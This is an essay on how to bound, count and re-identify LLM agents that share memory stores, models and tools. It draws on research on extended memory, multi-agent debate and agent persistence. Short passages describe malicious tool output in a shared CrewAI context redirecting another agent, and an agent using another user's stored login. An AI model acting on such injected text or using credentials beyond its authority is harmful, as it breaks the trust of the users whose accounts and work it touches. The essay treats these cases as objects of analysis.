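We can apply these tests without assuming that assistant 2 has a mind. If its harness searches the shared notes before every fix, Clark and Chalmers' first two conditions hold, because the assistant consults the store whenever it is relevant and can do so easily. The third held in the date code case, where the model treated the note as true and generated a fix from it. The fourth failed because assistant 1 wrote the note and assistant 2 had never processed the claim before. Since Clark and Chalmers doubt that the fourth condition is necessary, their account on balance favors counting the store as part of assistant 2's memory.

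A small change to the harness could reverse this. Clark says, in a later statement of the conditions that Adams and Aizawa quote, that the information should not usually be subject to critical scrutiny, unlike other people's opinions. Suppose the company labels each note with its author and has the model check the note's claim before changing any code. Assistant 2 would then treat the notes much as a person treats a colleague's opinion, and the store would be a weaker candidate for being part of the assistant. This precaution against false notes would therefore also shift the boundary, without changing the store or anyone's permissions.

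By Adams and Aizawa's standards, the store is outside the agent because its notes are English sentences, whose meaning depends on convention. The same reasoning excludes a private file that only assistant 2 can edit and the context that the harness sends to the model. That leaves only the model's internal processes as possible parts of a cognitive process, and someone would still have to show that they have non-derived content. This standard puts a human being's boundary near the skull, but for a language agent it would exclude nearly everything that distinguishes one assistant from another running on the same model.

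Neither side of this debate gives much reason to separate private notes from shared notes. Clark and Chalmers would probably include both if the assistant used them in the same way, and Adams and Aizawa would exclude both. Controllability separates them, because assistant 1 can change only the shared notes. This distinction helps in finding out how a false statement reached assistant 2, but it has little to do with whether the notes work as memory.

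### Measuring memory in the environment

Otto, the Martians and the two assistants are all imaginary. In *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary*, Martin, Mince and colleagues (2026) measured whether reinforcement learning agents need less internal memory when their surroundings contain useful traces.

They define an artifact as an observation that guarantees something about the past. More exactly, o is an artifact of a different observation o′ if the agent can observe o only after it has observed o′. In symbols, P(Oₜ′ = o′ | Oₜ = o) = 1 for some earlier time t′. For example, Alice folds the corner of a page when she stops reading and unfolds it when she starts again. Whenever she finds a folded page, she can be certain she saw it unfolded earlier.

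Their main theorem concerns how much of the past an agent needs to keep. Let H be a history with m observations, at least one of which is an artifact. Then there is a shorter history H′, with m − 1 observations, such that

I(Oₜ₊₁; H) = I(Oₜ₊₁; H′).

Here I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The shorter history is therefore just as good for predicting the next observation.

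To prove this, Martin and colleagues delete the earlier observation o′, which occurred k steps ago, and keep the artifact. The chain rule for mutual information gives

I(Oₜ₊₁; H) = I(Oₜ₊₁; H′) + I(Oₜ₊₁; Oₜ₋ₖ | H′).

The last term is what someone who already had H′ would learn from the deleted observation. It is zero because H′ contains the artifact, which makes the deleted observation certain. If a history contains several artifacts of different earlier observations, one observation can be deleted for each.

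This proof requires the artifact to establish both that the earlier observation occurred and when. If Alice could infer from a folded corner only that she had seen the page unfolded at some point, deleting that observation could lose information about when she saw it. Martin (2026), in slides also titled *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary*, gives a stricter definition that adds a condition on the steps between the two observations.

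The theorem shows that some of the record is redundant, but not that a learning agent will take advantage of this, so Martin and colleagues also ran experiments. They measure an agent's capacity by its number of learnable parameters, and compare an environment that contains artifacts with a copy in which noise removes the guarantee about the past. In the version of the definition in Martin's slides, an agent externalizes memory if two conditions hold. The agent must do at least as well with artifacts as some larger agent of the same design does without them, and every agent of that design that is no larger must do worse without them.

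### The grid experiments

The agents had to find a goal in a grid of 13 × 13 cells. Each cell displayed an 8 × 8 pattern of black and white pixels, which was mostly noise but differed slightly from cell to cell. An agent saw the 3 × 3 block of cells around it, an image of 24 × 24 pixels, and could move in four directions. The only reward was 1 for reaching the goal, after which the agent went back to the start.

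Martin and colleagues tested two standard learning methods, linear Q-learning and DQN. Linear Q-learning estimates the value of each action as a weighted sum of the pixels, and they gave these agents 16, 64, 256, 400 or 576 weights per action. DQN uses a neural network, which they varied from two layers of 4 units to three layers of 32. They ran every combination with 30 random initializations and used a one-sided test at the 0.05 level.

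In the control condition the agents saw only noise. In the other conditions they also saw a fixed path or set of shapes, or a fading trail that their own movements produced. The linear agents had these average total rewards:

| What the agent could see | 16 weights | 64 | 256 | 400 | 576 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No path | 184 | 1,921 | 6,842 | 6,434 | 7,784 |
| Shortest path to the goal | 6,467 | 6,969 | 9,697 | 9,272 | 9,514 |
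| Path 8 steps longer than the shortest | 553 | 2,655 | 8,896 | 8,874 | 9,258 |
| Misleading path that veers away | 335 | 3,134 | 7,346 | 9,143 | 9,553 |
| Random path | 146 | 3,900 | 8,292 | 8,102 | 9,005 |
| Landmarks (shapes such as a diamond) | 193 | 2,368 | 7,657 | 7,475 | 8,509 |
| The agent's own fading trail | 250 | 2,029 | 7,599 | 7,639 | 8,085 |

The shortest path had by far the largest effect. Agents with 16 weights per action and the path reached the goal more than three times as often as agents with 64 weights and no path. Martin and colleagues conclude that the environment supplied the equivalent of up to 48 weights per action (64 − 16). The effect was smaller for DQN, where three-layer networks with 16 units per layer averaged 4,313 with the path, compared with 4,179 for networks with 32 units and no path.

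The other fixed artifacts also helped. Among the linear agents, Martin and colleagues found three significant cases of externalization with the longer path, two each with the misleading and random paths, and one with the landmarks. They argue that the agents were not simply following paths, because a random path would not have helped them if they were.

It is less clear that memory was what helped the agents. The researchers drew the fixed paths before the agents started, so the paths recorded nothing the agents had done. They were more like signposts than Otto's notebook. The landmarks did not represent anyone's route, yet Martin and colleagues still found three cases of externalization with them, one among the linear agents and two among the DQN agents. Martin argues in the slides that if an agent achieves the same goal with less capacity, the missing capacity must have come from the environment.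 This assumes that each goal requires a fixed amount of capacity, but a visible path may simply make the task easier. As Martin and colleagues point out, an agent that can see the shortest path needs only a simple policy based on a few pixels.

Linear agents with fewer weights also saw fewer pixels, and an agent with 16 weights saw only a 4 × 4 patch around its position. A line across this patch is a much better guide than noise, so some of the effect may come from the agent's narrow view. This doesn't apply to the DQN agents, which received the whole image at every size.

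The fading trail is the closest to Otto's notebook, because the agent produced it and later used it. At each step, 8 new pixels marked the agent's latest move while older pixels gradually disappeared. Linear agents with 256 weights and a trail scored 7,599, significantly more than the 6,434 of agents with 400 weights and no trail. But the agents with 400 weights had done slightly worse than the control agents with 256, which made them easier to beat. Among agents with 256 weights, those with a trail visited the goal 757 more times than those without, a difference of only about 1.4 standard errors. At 400 weights, the evidence for externalization was not significant at the 0.05 level. The support for memory that an agent writes for itself is therefore much weaker than the support from the main result, which used the shortest path.

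Martin and colleagues also compare their artifacts with three criteria from earlier work on slime mold trails. Under these criteria, an external memory should be valuable for making decisions, be changeable, and have some process that selects what is relevant. The fading trail meets all three. The fixed paths can't change, so they fail the second criterion, but Martin and colleagues suggest that the criteria may need refining, since reading seems to matter more than writing in these tasks. They also stress that nothing rewarded the agents for leaving or using a trail, which means an agent can come to rely on its surroundings without being designed to.

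### Does serving as memory make something part of the agent?

Even if the trail is memory, it may not be part of the agent. Martin and colleagues first fix the interface between agent and environment, and an artifact is by definition something the agent observes across that interface. They conclude that memory can extend beyond the boundary into the environment. If we redrew the boundary to include the trail, the pixels would count toward the agent's own capacity, and we could no longer say that the agent had externalized anything. We therefore can't use the experiments to decide where the boundary should go.

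AI researchers had noticed much earlier that the same information can be stored inside or outside the agent. In *Lifeworld Analysis*, Agre and Horswill (1997) studied several versions of a program called Toast whose control structures looked very different. They showed that the versions all implemented a common control structure but used different conventions for recording the state of the task in the positions or states of objects. They found it convenient to treat internal and external state in the same way, but they did not want to merge agents and environments into one big machine, because such an account could no longer describe how an agent adapts to its surroundings.

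Clark and Chalmers would go further than Martin and colleagues and include an outside resource in the agent when the agent relies on it as Otto relies on his notebook. Their best reason is that this simplifies the explanation of many actions. The same reasoning works for assistant 2 when its notes are accurate. It is easier to say that the assistant had stored the location of a fault than to describe how its harness searched a database and copied a sentence into the context. After the broken calendar, however, the shorter explanation omits the step the company most needs to know about, which is that assistant 1 had written down a guess.

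## How many agents are there when modules are shared?

If the notes store is part of both assistants' memories, the company has either two agents that share a part or one agent that does two jobs. Which description fits better depends partly on what the assistants share, because sharing weights connects them very differently from sharing a notes file.

### Six kinds of sharing

| Shared module | Example | Can one agent change what another does later? |
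|---|---|---|
| Weights | Both assistants call the same hosted model | No, unless the provider trains the model on their records |
| Read-only knowledge base | Both look things up in one product manual | No |
| Writable store | Both read and write the notes | Yes |
| Tool | Both run programs on one test server | Only if the tool keeps something from one use to the next |
| Subagent | Both send work to a reviewer | Only if one running reviewer serves both and keeps its history |
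| Controller | One model call chooses the actions of both | Yes, through the context they share |

Agents that share a model's weights also share its tendencies. If the model tends to blame date-handling code when an export fails, both assistants will tend to blame it, even without communicating. But calling the model doesn't change its weights, so nothing assistant 1 does can reach assistant 2 through them. In *Context Lake*, a position paper on databases for agents, Jiang (2026) argues that one agent's discovery can reach the others only through a memory outside the model.

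A read-only knowledge base works much like the weights. A wrong entry in the manual would mislead both assistants, and the staff might take their agreement as confirmation. The main difference is that an editor could correct the manual in a minute, while correcting the weights would take further training.

When agents share a tool, the answer depends on what the tool stores between uses. A calculator gives the same result whoever used it last, but a test server may still contain the previous user's files. *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems* (2026) describes how such leftovers could spread in CrewAI, a framework for building teams of agents. Malicious text in the output of one agent's tool could enter the shared context and change what another agent does. This comes from an analysis of how the framework works, not from a reported incident. In tests of 20 models, the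 paper reports contamination rates from 20% to 100%. The rate was zero when the hidden state wasn't tied to a name, such as the key under which a program saves a user's preference.

If each assistant starts a fresh reviewer, the two reviewers have the same weights and instructions but no contact. A single reviewer that kept running and remembered earlier reviews would be another kind of writable store, because a question from assistant 1 could affect its later verdict on assistant 2's fix.

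A shared controller joins agents most closely. *When Prompts Control Robots* (2026) describes a system in which one model call reads every robot's observations and picks all their actions. In a few small trials, using separate calls for the robots stopped bad input to one from spreading to another.

### The path of one note

The two assistants have no common controller, so assistant 1's false claim about the date code had to reach assistant 2 through the store. In the hour between when the note was written and when it was retrieved, assistant 2's weights, prompt, permissions and harness code stayed the same. Only what its harness would find when it searched for notes about the crash changed, and that was enough to make assistant 2 edit the date code.

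Without the note, the model might have asked to see the export code or tried to reproduce the crash. We can write an agent as a function from histories to probabilities of actions. Let λ₂ be assistant 2, h its history without the note, and h′ the same history with the note. Then λ₂(h′) gives a higher probability to editing the date code than λ₂(h) does. We can describe the same events in two ways. If we count the store as outside assistant 2, assistant 1 supplied a new observation and left λ₂ unchanged. If we count it as inside, assistant 1 changed part of assistant 2.

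If the false statement had been in a read-only manual instead, both assistants would have started with it and neither would have influenced the other. In either case, the staff would see both assistants blaming the date code, so they could not tell from the agreement alone whether one had influenced the other.

Agents can pass on corrections through a shared writable store as easily as mistakes. Jiang imagines a warehouse where one agent finds that a returned item is defective, and a second agent lowers the stock count from two to one. Forty milliseconds later, a third agent, which needs two items for an order, sees the new count and asks for approval to split the shipment. The example is invented, and Jiang works for a company building this kind of database, but the correction spreads by the same mechanism that broke the calendar.

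*Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) lists four things that a shared store should control: who may read an entry, which version is current, where the entry came from and how it moves between agents. A record of where the note came from might have helped the company, because it would have shown that nobody had checked the date code. Better control over who could read the notes would not have helped, since assistant 2 was supposed to read them.

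### How false entries spread

In *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran teams of six agents for six rounds with a shared memory store. In each round, every agent read the store and its own fictional sources, then proposed claims. A policy selected which claims to admit, and every agent could retrieve the admitted claims from the next round on. At the end, a separate model answered a question using only the store. Li and colleagues ran 100 configurations with each of four models: Qwen3.5-9B, Gemma-3-12B, Llama-3.1-8B and Claude Opus 5.

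When the store held one false belief and no competing true one, the final model asserted the false belief in 97% to 99% of cases. Claude Opus 5 did barely better than the three much smaller models. When the store also held a true belief, the answer gave only the false value in 15% of 160 cases and both values in another 29%. The models differed more in this condition, with the false value appearing in 60% of Qwen's answers and 16% of Claude's. The true belief helped less as false ones accumulated. With three or more false beliefs beside a true one, 42% of answers gave only the false value.

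The 97% figure probably overstates the danger to assistant 2, which could have opened the export code. The answering model had no other source, so its only real alternative was to give no answer, as it did in all 1,551 cases where the policy had admitted nothing.

Li and colleagues also tested whether reading one another's claims led the agents to produce more false ones. They admitted every claim and ran 60 of the configurations with and without the agents' access to the store. With Claude Opus 5, removing access cut the number of proposed claims from 8.3 to 2.2 per configuration, but the number of false entries fell only from 28 to 27. Nearly all the falsehoods came from the agents' original sources. The shared store added repetition, so someone who counted how many agents supported a claim would have overestimated the evidence for it.

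Counting independent sources instead of agents does not reliably keep out false claims. Li and colleagues tested a policy that had perfect information about which sources had copied which. It rejected every copy, but when a second source made the same false claim without copying the first, the policy admitted the claim 95% of the time. A simpler policy, which admitted claims only from authoritative types of source, kept false answers to 6–9%, compared with 22–47% for the other policies that regularly gave answers. But when a reworded copy of a false claim carried an authoritative label, false answers under this simpler policy rose to 70%.

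A store can also fill with errors when only one agent uses it. In *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (2026), an agent wrote to its own store in good faith, based on what it had read there, and the share of false records could reach 99%. When several agents share a store, according to the survey *Always-On Agents* (2026), a bad entry can also spread faster than their separate checks can contain it, because each agent relies on the store.

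Errors can pass through direct messages as well. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured how individual agents respond to errors in their input, then used these measurements to predict how errors would spread through whole systems. They tested three Qwen models in six workflows and ten settings. Their predictions had an average rank correlation of 0.84 with the results, compared with 0.47 for a regression that predicted the spread directly. The agents' separate responses help predict what the team will do, which is a practical reason to describe it as several agents even when its members share weights.

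### Counting the two assistants

The number of agents in the company's system depends on what we count. In the table, we assume that assistant 2 starts the reviewer and that the reviewer has no notes store of its own.

| What we count | Without the reviewer | With the reviewer running |
|---|---|---|
| Sets of weights | 1 | 1 |
| Control loops | 2 | 3, or 2 if the reviewer's loop is part of assistant 2's |
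| Contexts | 2 | 3 |
| Writable memory stores | 1 | 1 |
| Owners | 1 | 1 |

If we count agents by their weights, the two assistants are the same agent, and so is a stranger's travel planner that runs on the provider's same model. This count is useful for predicting which systems will make similar mistakes or change when the provider updates the model, but it helps little in finding out who broke the calendar.

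Counting loops and counting contexts usually give the same total because each harness keeps one history. The totals can differ when agents have separate jobs but see the same text. According to the survey *Empowering Real-World* (2025), all the agent roles in systems such as MetaGPT and ChatDev share one context, which includes the requirements and the codebase. An engineer and a tester that differ only in their instructions could be counted as two agents or as one agent taking turns at two jobs.

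The two counts also differ when the reviewer is included. The reviewer has its own context, which contains its instructions and the proposed fix. It also runs a loop, but that loop starts and ends within a single action by assistant 2. If the reviewer is just the evaluation step of assistant 2's decision cycle, its loop is part of assistant 2's loop and there are still two agents.

The company could make the reviewer's opinion more independent by using a different model and withholding the note. There would then be two sets of weights, but still three contexts.

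**Memory store.** If we count memory stores, the assistants are one agent, and the company could make them two by giving each its own notes file. They would still do the same jobs with the same model. Counting stores is useful for working out how far a false entry can spread without anyone copying it, but it seems a poor way to count agents.

**Owner.** One company owns both assistants. If a contractor owned assistant 2, there would be two owners, but the note could still have caused the same bad fix.

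An agent with one owner may act for many people. *Whose Credential Is It?* (2026) studied an agent that kept several users' login details in one memory, in a simulated environment with 99 users. The agent used another person's account mainly when the memory held no login for the current user and exactly one other person's login, worded as if it were the current user's own. Misuse almost disappeared when the current user's login was also there. This agent had one loop and one store but held the authority of several people, and it kept each person's authority separate largely through the wording of its notes. In *No Attacker Needed*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) describe a related problem in which valid information from one user worsens results for another.

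Contexts seem the best unit for counting agents in the case of the broken calendar. The false claim began in one context and spread to another through the store, which we would miss if we counted the assistants as one agent.

### Is there anything unique to count?

Wu and Or (2025), in *Towards Open Complex Human—AI Agents Collaboration System for Problem-Solving and Knowledge Management*, raise a more basic doubt, which is whether such systems contain any true agents at all. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

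1. An agent must have a clearly bounded identity that is not interchangeable with another's.
2. Anyone can copy a current AI agent, or swap its memory, model and tools with those of another instance.
3. So nothing genuinely unique distinguishes one of these agents from another.
4. So they are not true agents in the sense that humans are.

Wu and Or contrast this with people, who act in only one place at a time and whose memory can't be removed without damaging their reasoning. They propose four "pillars" of agenthood. Identity means the agent maintains itself and is not interchangeable. Wholeness means its parts depend deeply on one another. Autonomy means its goals come from within, and continuity means it has a single history.

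An obvious reply is that two things can be exactly alike and still be two. Two copies of a novel may contain the same words, but tearing a page out of one leaves the other complete. Philosophers call being exactly alike qualitative identity, and being one and the same thing numerical identity. Suppose the company starts two instances of assistant 2 with the same weights, prompt and notes. A message sent to the first doesn't reach the second. There were already two instances before the message arrived, even though they were alike in every module.

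Step 3 is therefore ambiguous. If it means that two instances may have all the same parts, it is true but doesn't show that there is only one instance, or none. If it means that nothing makes them two, it doesn't follow from step 2.

Wu and Or's own suggestions for making agents more unique support this reply. One is to record each agent's identity in a cryptographic ledger so that a copy would count as a new entity. The ledger entry wouldn't change the agent's weights, memory or tools. If the entry is enough to make the copy distinct, being distinct doesn't require different or irreplaceable parts.

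Step 1 is also doubtful. The formal definition of an agent as a function from histories to actions does not require an agent to be unique, and Wu and Or support the requirement mainly by comparison with humans. Interchangeability might still matter for other reasons. For example, if two instances are exactly alike, the company may have no reason to care which one fixes a bug.

But the reply only deals with copies, such as two identical notebooks. The assistants share a single notes store, which is like one notebook with two readers. Wu and Or describe a "two-headed" agent, in which two language models share resources. It can act as one unit or as two agents, depending on how we group its processes. The fact that identical things can be two doesn't settle how many agents there are here, because the heads needn't be identical and the difficulty comes from what they share.

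For such cases, Wu and Or use Herbert Simon's idea of an interface between a system's inner and outer environments. They treat all the modules behind one coherent interface as a single artifact, however many heads it has, and they place a module in the environment if outside forces can publicly access it. By this rule the company has two agents, because one assistant takes in reports and labels them while the other takes in bugs and changes code. The notes store would presumably belong to the environment of both. But the rule gives a definite count only once someone has chosen an interface. A customer who sends in a complaint and later receives a repaired program deals with a single interface, and from her side there is one artifact with the store inside it.

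### One agent or several with the same computing budget

A separate question is whether dividing a system into agents changes what it can do. Comparisons with a team are often unfair to the single agent because the team makes more model calls. K agents that talk for T rounds make about K × T calls, so five agents debating for three rounds make about 15, while the single agent may make only one.

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, give a theoretical reason to expect little from the division. Let Y be the correct answer, C the whole context available to a single agent, and M = g(C) the messages that members of a team produce from that context. Then

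I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M),

where I is mutual information, so the messages can't tell us more about the answer than the context does. An agent that has C could also generate M for itself and apply whatever rule the team would have used to answer. Its lowest possible error rate is therefore no higher than the team's. This holds for an ideal reasoner that has all the team's information. A real model may overlook something in a long context that a well-chosen message would have brought out.

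Tran and Kiela then tested four models on questions that require several facts. They set the same limit on thinking tokens (the text a model generates before its answer) for one agent and for five team designs. In the sequential design, a planner splits the question into steps for a chain of workers. In parallel roles, workers with different jobs all consider the whole question. In debate, two agents answer and then criticize each other. The table gives the average share of correct answers for these three designs.

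| Token limit | Single agent | Sequential | Parallel roles | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.290 | 0.364 | 0.363 | 0.370 |
| 500 | 0.390 | 0.376 | 0.365 | 0.380 |
| 1,000 | 0.418 | 0.379 | 0.381 | 0.388 |
| 2,000 | 0.421 | 0.389 | 0.398 | 0.403 |
| 5,000 | 0.427 | 0.386 | 0.417 | 0.420 |
| 10,000 | 0.426 | 0.387 | 0.423 | 0.420 |

The teams won only with a limit of 100 tokens, where no system produced useful reasoning. The single agent had its clearest lead at 1,000 tokens, and by 10,000 it was almost level with parallel roles and debate. Systems did not have to use the whole budget, and the single agent generally used fewer tokens than the teams. For the Gemini models, Tran and Kiela could measure thinking only approximately.

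They also damaged the context to see when a team would help. The single agent did better than the sequential team when 30% of the tokens were masked or replaced by random ones, but the team did better at 70%. Adding irrelevant sentences did not produce this reversal.

Researchers disagree about the number of agents even in these experiments. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026), an audit of nine published studies, defines a thread as a series of model calls that read only the task and that thread's own earlier outputs. A system counts as multi-agent if at least one call can read another thread's output. By this definition, Tran and Kiela's sequential team is a single thread with longer reasoning. In their study, the teams' average difference from the single agent is −0.007 with the sequential team included and +0.002 without it. The difference is tiny either way, but its sign depends on whether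 a planner and its workers count as several agents or one.

Across the audit, teams scored an average of 4.2 percentage points below baselines that drew several independent answers or had a matched budget. In 123 comparisons, a team beat a single quick answer and the study also reported a sampled baseline. The team's lead disappeared against that stronger baseline in 53 of them. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi notes that six of the nine studies were themselves skeptical audits, so the average does not represent the whole literature.

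*PACE* also includes a new experiment with the small model Llama 3.1 8B. Five copies of the model debated 250 multiple-choice questions for three rounds and got 56.7% right. Voting among 16 independent answers used fewer tokens and got 58.1% right, which is not significantly different. But the debaters all ended on the same wrong answer for 16.4% of questions, compared with 2.4% for five independent answers. Reading one another's messages made their errors more alike than the shared weights alone did.

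A team should have a better chance when its members know different things, since the argument from mutual information no longer applies to any one member. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gave five agents four common criteria that favored a wrong choice, and gave each agent two of six further criteria that favored the right one. The results over 200 items were:

| Arrangement | Correct |
|---|---|
| Vote of 30 calls with no communication | 1.0% |
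| Debate | 18.2% |
| Debate with messages taken from unrelated items | 24.8% |
| Guessing among four choices | 25.0% |
| One call with all the evidence | 92.5% |

Debate did better than voting with about the same amount of computation, but worse than guessing, and messages about other items helped more than messages about the item being debated. Every agent mentioned all its private criteria in only 6% of items. When an agent had chosen the same wrong answer that all four of its peers named, it changed its answer 4.4% of the time in a real debate, compared with 63% when the messages came from other items. The agents mostly shared their conclusions and left out the evidence, as assistant 1 did when it wrote down where the fault was without saying why. A larger model might share evidence better, although a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model got none of 50 items right in a further test.

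*WybeCoder* (2026) reports a more successful kind of sharing. The system writes verified code by splitting a problem into subgoals for agents that share state. Using GPT-5, its developers compared giving a budget of calls to one copy of the system with dividing it between two independent copies. One copy worked better for budgets up to about 1,200 calls, whereas for sequential agents the limit was about 22. The two designs differ in more than their shared state, so sharing can't explain the whole gap. But the comparison suggests a way to measure how far a group of agents works as one system, by finding how large its budget must be before splitting it with a second, separate group works better.

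## Is it the same agent after its modules are replaced or copied?

Counting contexts works fairly well at a single moment. But over several days, a harness may shorten a context, send it to a different model or copy it to a second instance. The company then needs some other reason to say that today's assistant 2 is the same assistant it had last week.

### Seven operations on a running agent

Zhao and Zhao (2026), in *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents*, distinguish several changes that people often describe simply as resuming or forking an agent. They define the agent as a persistent part, P = (I, M, B), where I is a record of its identity, such as its name, relationships and values. M is its memory, including unfinished work, and B is its "body", which covers code, prompts, tools and policies. The model, harness and host machine that run P are replaceable, as are the chat accounts that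 connect it to users.

| Operation | What changes | Is it the same agent? |
|---|---|---|
| Restart | Only the running process | Yes |
| Resume | A session or queued task reopens | Yes, if the same P is loaded |
| Migrate | The model, harness, host or chat channel | Yes, once checks confirm that P is intact |
| Evolve | Skills, prompts or code in B | Same lineage, new version of the body |
| Update identity | I | Same lineage, new version of the identity |
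| Replicate | A second process runs from the same saved state | Shared lineage, and only coordination can make one copy the sole continuation |
| Fork | Someone creates an independently governed P | No |

To compare this with other views, suppose assistant 2 is partway through a long job, rebuilding the calendar it broke, and its harness keeps one context throughout. On day 1, the provider retires the hosted model and the company connects the assistant to a successor. On day 2, the context is nearly full, so the harness replaces it with a summary. On day 3, the company copies the context and starts a second instance to speed up the work. On day 4, the company gives one of the copies new instructions. After each change, we can ask whether it is still the same assistant, judging separately by its weights, continuity of memory, goals and account (the login it works under).

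### Day 1: a new model

If an agent is identified by its weights, assistant 2 ended when the company switched models. It continues if memory is the criterion, because the new model receives the same context and can read the same notes. The assistant also keeps the same account. It is harder to tell whether its goals are the same. Its instructions haven't changed, but the old model may have asked an engineer before deleting anything, and the new one may not.

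Zhao and Zhao would call it the same agent. They argue that defining an agent as a model plus a harness explains what produces its current behavior, but not what must continue for two runs at different times to belong to one agent. They tried their scheme on Enoch, an open-source agent. One installed Enoch agent kept its identity record, memory, code version and task numbers through a change of host, a joint change from Codex to Claude, and a change of chat service. In a supervised trial, Enoch also switched from Codex to another runtime, Muse, and back five times, succeeding on the first attempt each time.

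These tests show that the records survived. Zhao and Zhao don't claim that the agent behaved the same way afterwards. And because they define the agent by its records, the tests can't show whether that definition is right. Someone who thinks the model is the agent could accept every result and say that a new agent had taken over the old one's files.

The philosopher David Chalmers has reasons for leaving the model out that don't depend on how anyone manages the files. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, asks what a person is talking to when she talks to a chatbot. He calls it a quasi-agent, something we can interpret as having beliefs and desires whether or not it really has them. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, sets out the four candidates that Chalmers considers:

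1. The model itself, such as GPT-4o. But weights are just numbers, and they produce no replies until a computer runs them.
2. A hardware instance, meaning particular machines that run the model. But these machines serve many chats at once, and a provider can move a chat to others without the user noticing.
3. A virtual instance, meaning one running copy of the model that different machines implement over time. But a user can switch models during a conversation, and this doesn't seem to destroy whatever she was talking to.
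4. A thread, meaning a series of instances joined by the conversation's history. Chalmers prefers this one.

An instance succeeds an earlier one if the earlier one's history (its context plus the latest input and output) becomes the later one's context. A thread is a series in which each instance succeeds the one before. Chalmers compares such virtual things to the shopping cart on a website, which a customer can fill and empty although machines around the world implement it. His preference also fits his sympathy for psychological theories of personal identity, on which a person continues through memories and other mental links, whatever happens to the body. On this account, assistant 2 survives day 1 because the new model receives the old one's history.

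The same reasoning covers routing, where a service sends each message to whichever model suits it. If an agent is identified by its weights, the assistant might begin and end several times in an afternoon. Congdon thinks routing is also a problem for identifying an agent with a thread. Some versions of GPT-5 send one message to a fast model and the next to a slower reasoning model, and he counts these as two threads in one conversation. But by Chalmers's definition they form a single thread, because the second model receives the history from the first.

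Congdon also expects that two models could take turns producing single tokens and still give a coherent reply, although he hasn't tried it. He concludes that if threads exist at all, they exist at the level of single tokens, each of which results from the preceding context and the weights that produced it. This is a good reason not to look for one model behind each thread, but Chalmers had already allowed for changes of model. Congdon's argument does make a thread seem more like a record that successive models read than a thing that acts, and such a record may not be enough to count as an agent.

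### Day 2: a summary in place of the history

The summary does not change the weights or the account. The assistant keeps its goals if the summary includes them. For example, an engineer may have said at the start of the job that the format of saved calendars must not change. If the summary omits this instruction, the assistant loses part of its goal, although nobody decided to change it.

Memory is less straightforward. When the harness compacts the history, it passes on a shorter text based on it, whereas Chalmers's definition requires the history itself. Read literally, the definition would start a new thread at every compaction, several times during a long job. It seems better to let a good summary count, since the point of the successor relation is that each instance has memories from the last. But then we need to know how much of the history a summary may lose and still count.

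*Agent Identity Evals* (2025) suggests treating an agent as the same at times t and t′ if each of its identifying attributes, aᵢ, has moved by no more than a set tolerance, εᵢ: d(aᵢ,ₜ, aᵢ,ₜ′) ≤ εᵢ for every i, where d is a distance. Suppose the only attribute is how often assistant 2 asks permission before a risky change, and the tolerance is 10 percentage points. It asks in 60% of cases on Monday, 52% on Tuesday and 44% on Wednesday. Tuesday's assistant matches both Monday's and Wednesday's, but Monday's and Wednesday's differ by 16 points, so they don't match each other. But if Monday's agent is the same as Tuesday's, and Tuesday's is the same as Wednesday's, then Monday's must be the same as Wednesday's. *Agent Identity Evals* assumes a distance for which matches carry over in this way, but an ordinary distance doesn't guarantee it.

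In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit addressed this by distinguishing two relations. Psychological connectedness consists of direct links, such as remembering an experience or carrying out an earlier intention. Psychological continuity consists of overlapping chains of strong connectedness. An old woman may remember nothing from age five and still be continuous with the child, because she remembers being forty, at forty she remembered being twenty, and at twenty she remembered being five. Unlike connectedness, continuity is transitive. Assistant 2 could therefore go through twenty summaries and remain continuous with the agent that started the job, even if no sentence from the first day survived.

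The Ship of Theseus is a similar case. If the crew replaces one plank at a time, each repair leaves nearly all of the ship in place, and most people would say that the ship survives. Edits to skills and harness code usually leave most of the agent in place too. The switch on day 1 replaced a much larger part at once, which is a reason to be less sure that the agent stayed the same, though its context and notes were kept.

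There may be no exact point at which an agent stops being the same agent. *Never forget where you came from*, a set of lecture notes on Parfit, summarizes his Combined Spectrum, a range of imaginary cases in which surgeons replace more and more of a person's body and mind. Somewhere in the middle, whether the result is the same person becomes an empty question, with nothing further to find out. Similarly, if one summary keeps nine tenths of the assistant's history and another keeps a single line, an engineer can say exactly what each one leaves out without knowing where the old agent ended.

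*Persistent Identity in AI Agents* (2026) argues that human identity survives brain damage because it is spread across several "anchors", while current agents keep theirs in one memory store. Its system, SOUL.PY, separates identity from memory. Assistant 2's harness could similarly keep the assistant's role and standing limits in a separate file and reload it after every summary, which would have preserved the rule about calendar formats. But the file might not be enough, because *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) reports that keeping a persona's description in the context did not guarantee that the agent kept answering as that persona.

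### Day 3: a copy

Thomas Hobbes made the ship of Theseus puzzle harder by imagining that someone collects the discarded planks and builds a second ship from them. One ship has the original parts and the other has the unbroken history of repairs, so both have some claim to be the ship of Theseus. The company would face the same problem if it could still run the old model on a saved copy of the old context.

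On day 3 the claims are even closer, because copies A and B have the same weights, remembered history and goals. Both also use assistant 2's account until the company gives one of them another. Copy A has kept the original process, but few people would think that matters much, since a routine restart also replaces the process.

Copying an assistant creates a logical problem. Let X be the assistant before copying, and let A and B be the two assistants afterward. If X is identical to both A and B, then A and B must be the same agent. But they aren't, because a message to one doesn't reach the other. So X can't be identical to both, although each has everything that normally makes us say an agent has continued.

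Parfit argues that identity isn't what matters. In his Branch Line case, a machine on Earth scans a man and builds a replica of him on Mars, but leaves the original alive with a damaged heart that will soon fail. According to *Never forget where you came from*, the replica isn't the man, but the man has as much reason for special concern about the replica's future as about his own. If Parfit is right, the company doesn't need to decide which copy is assistant 2. It can check whether each copy has the assistant's knowledge and will continue its work, as both do on day 3.

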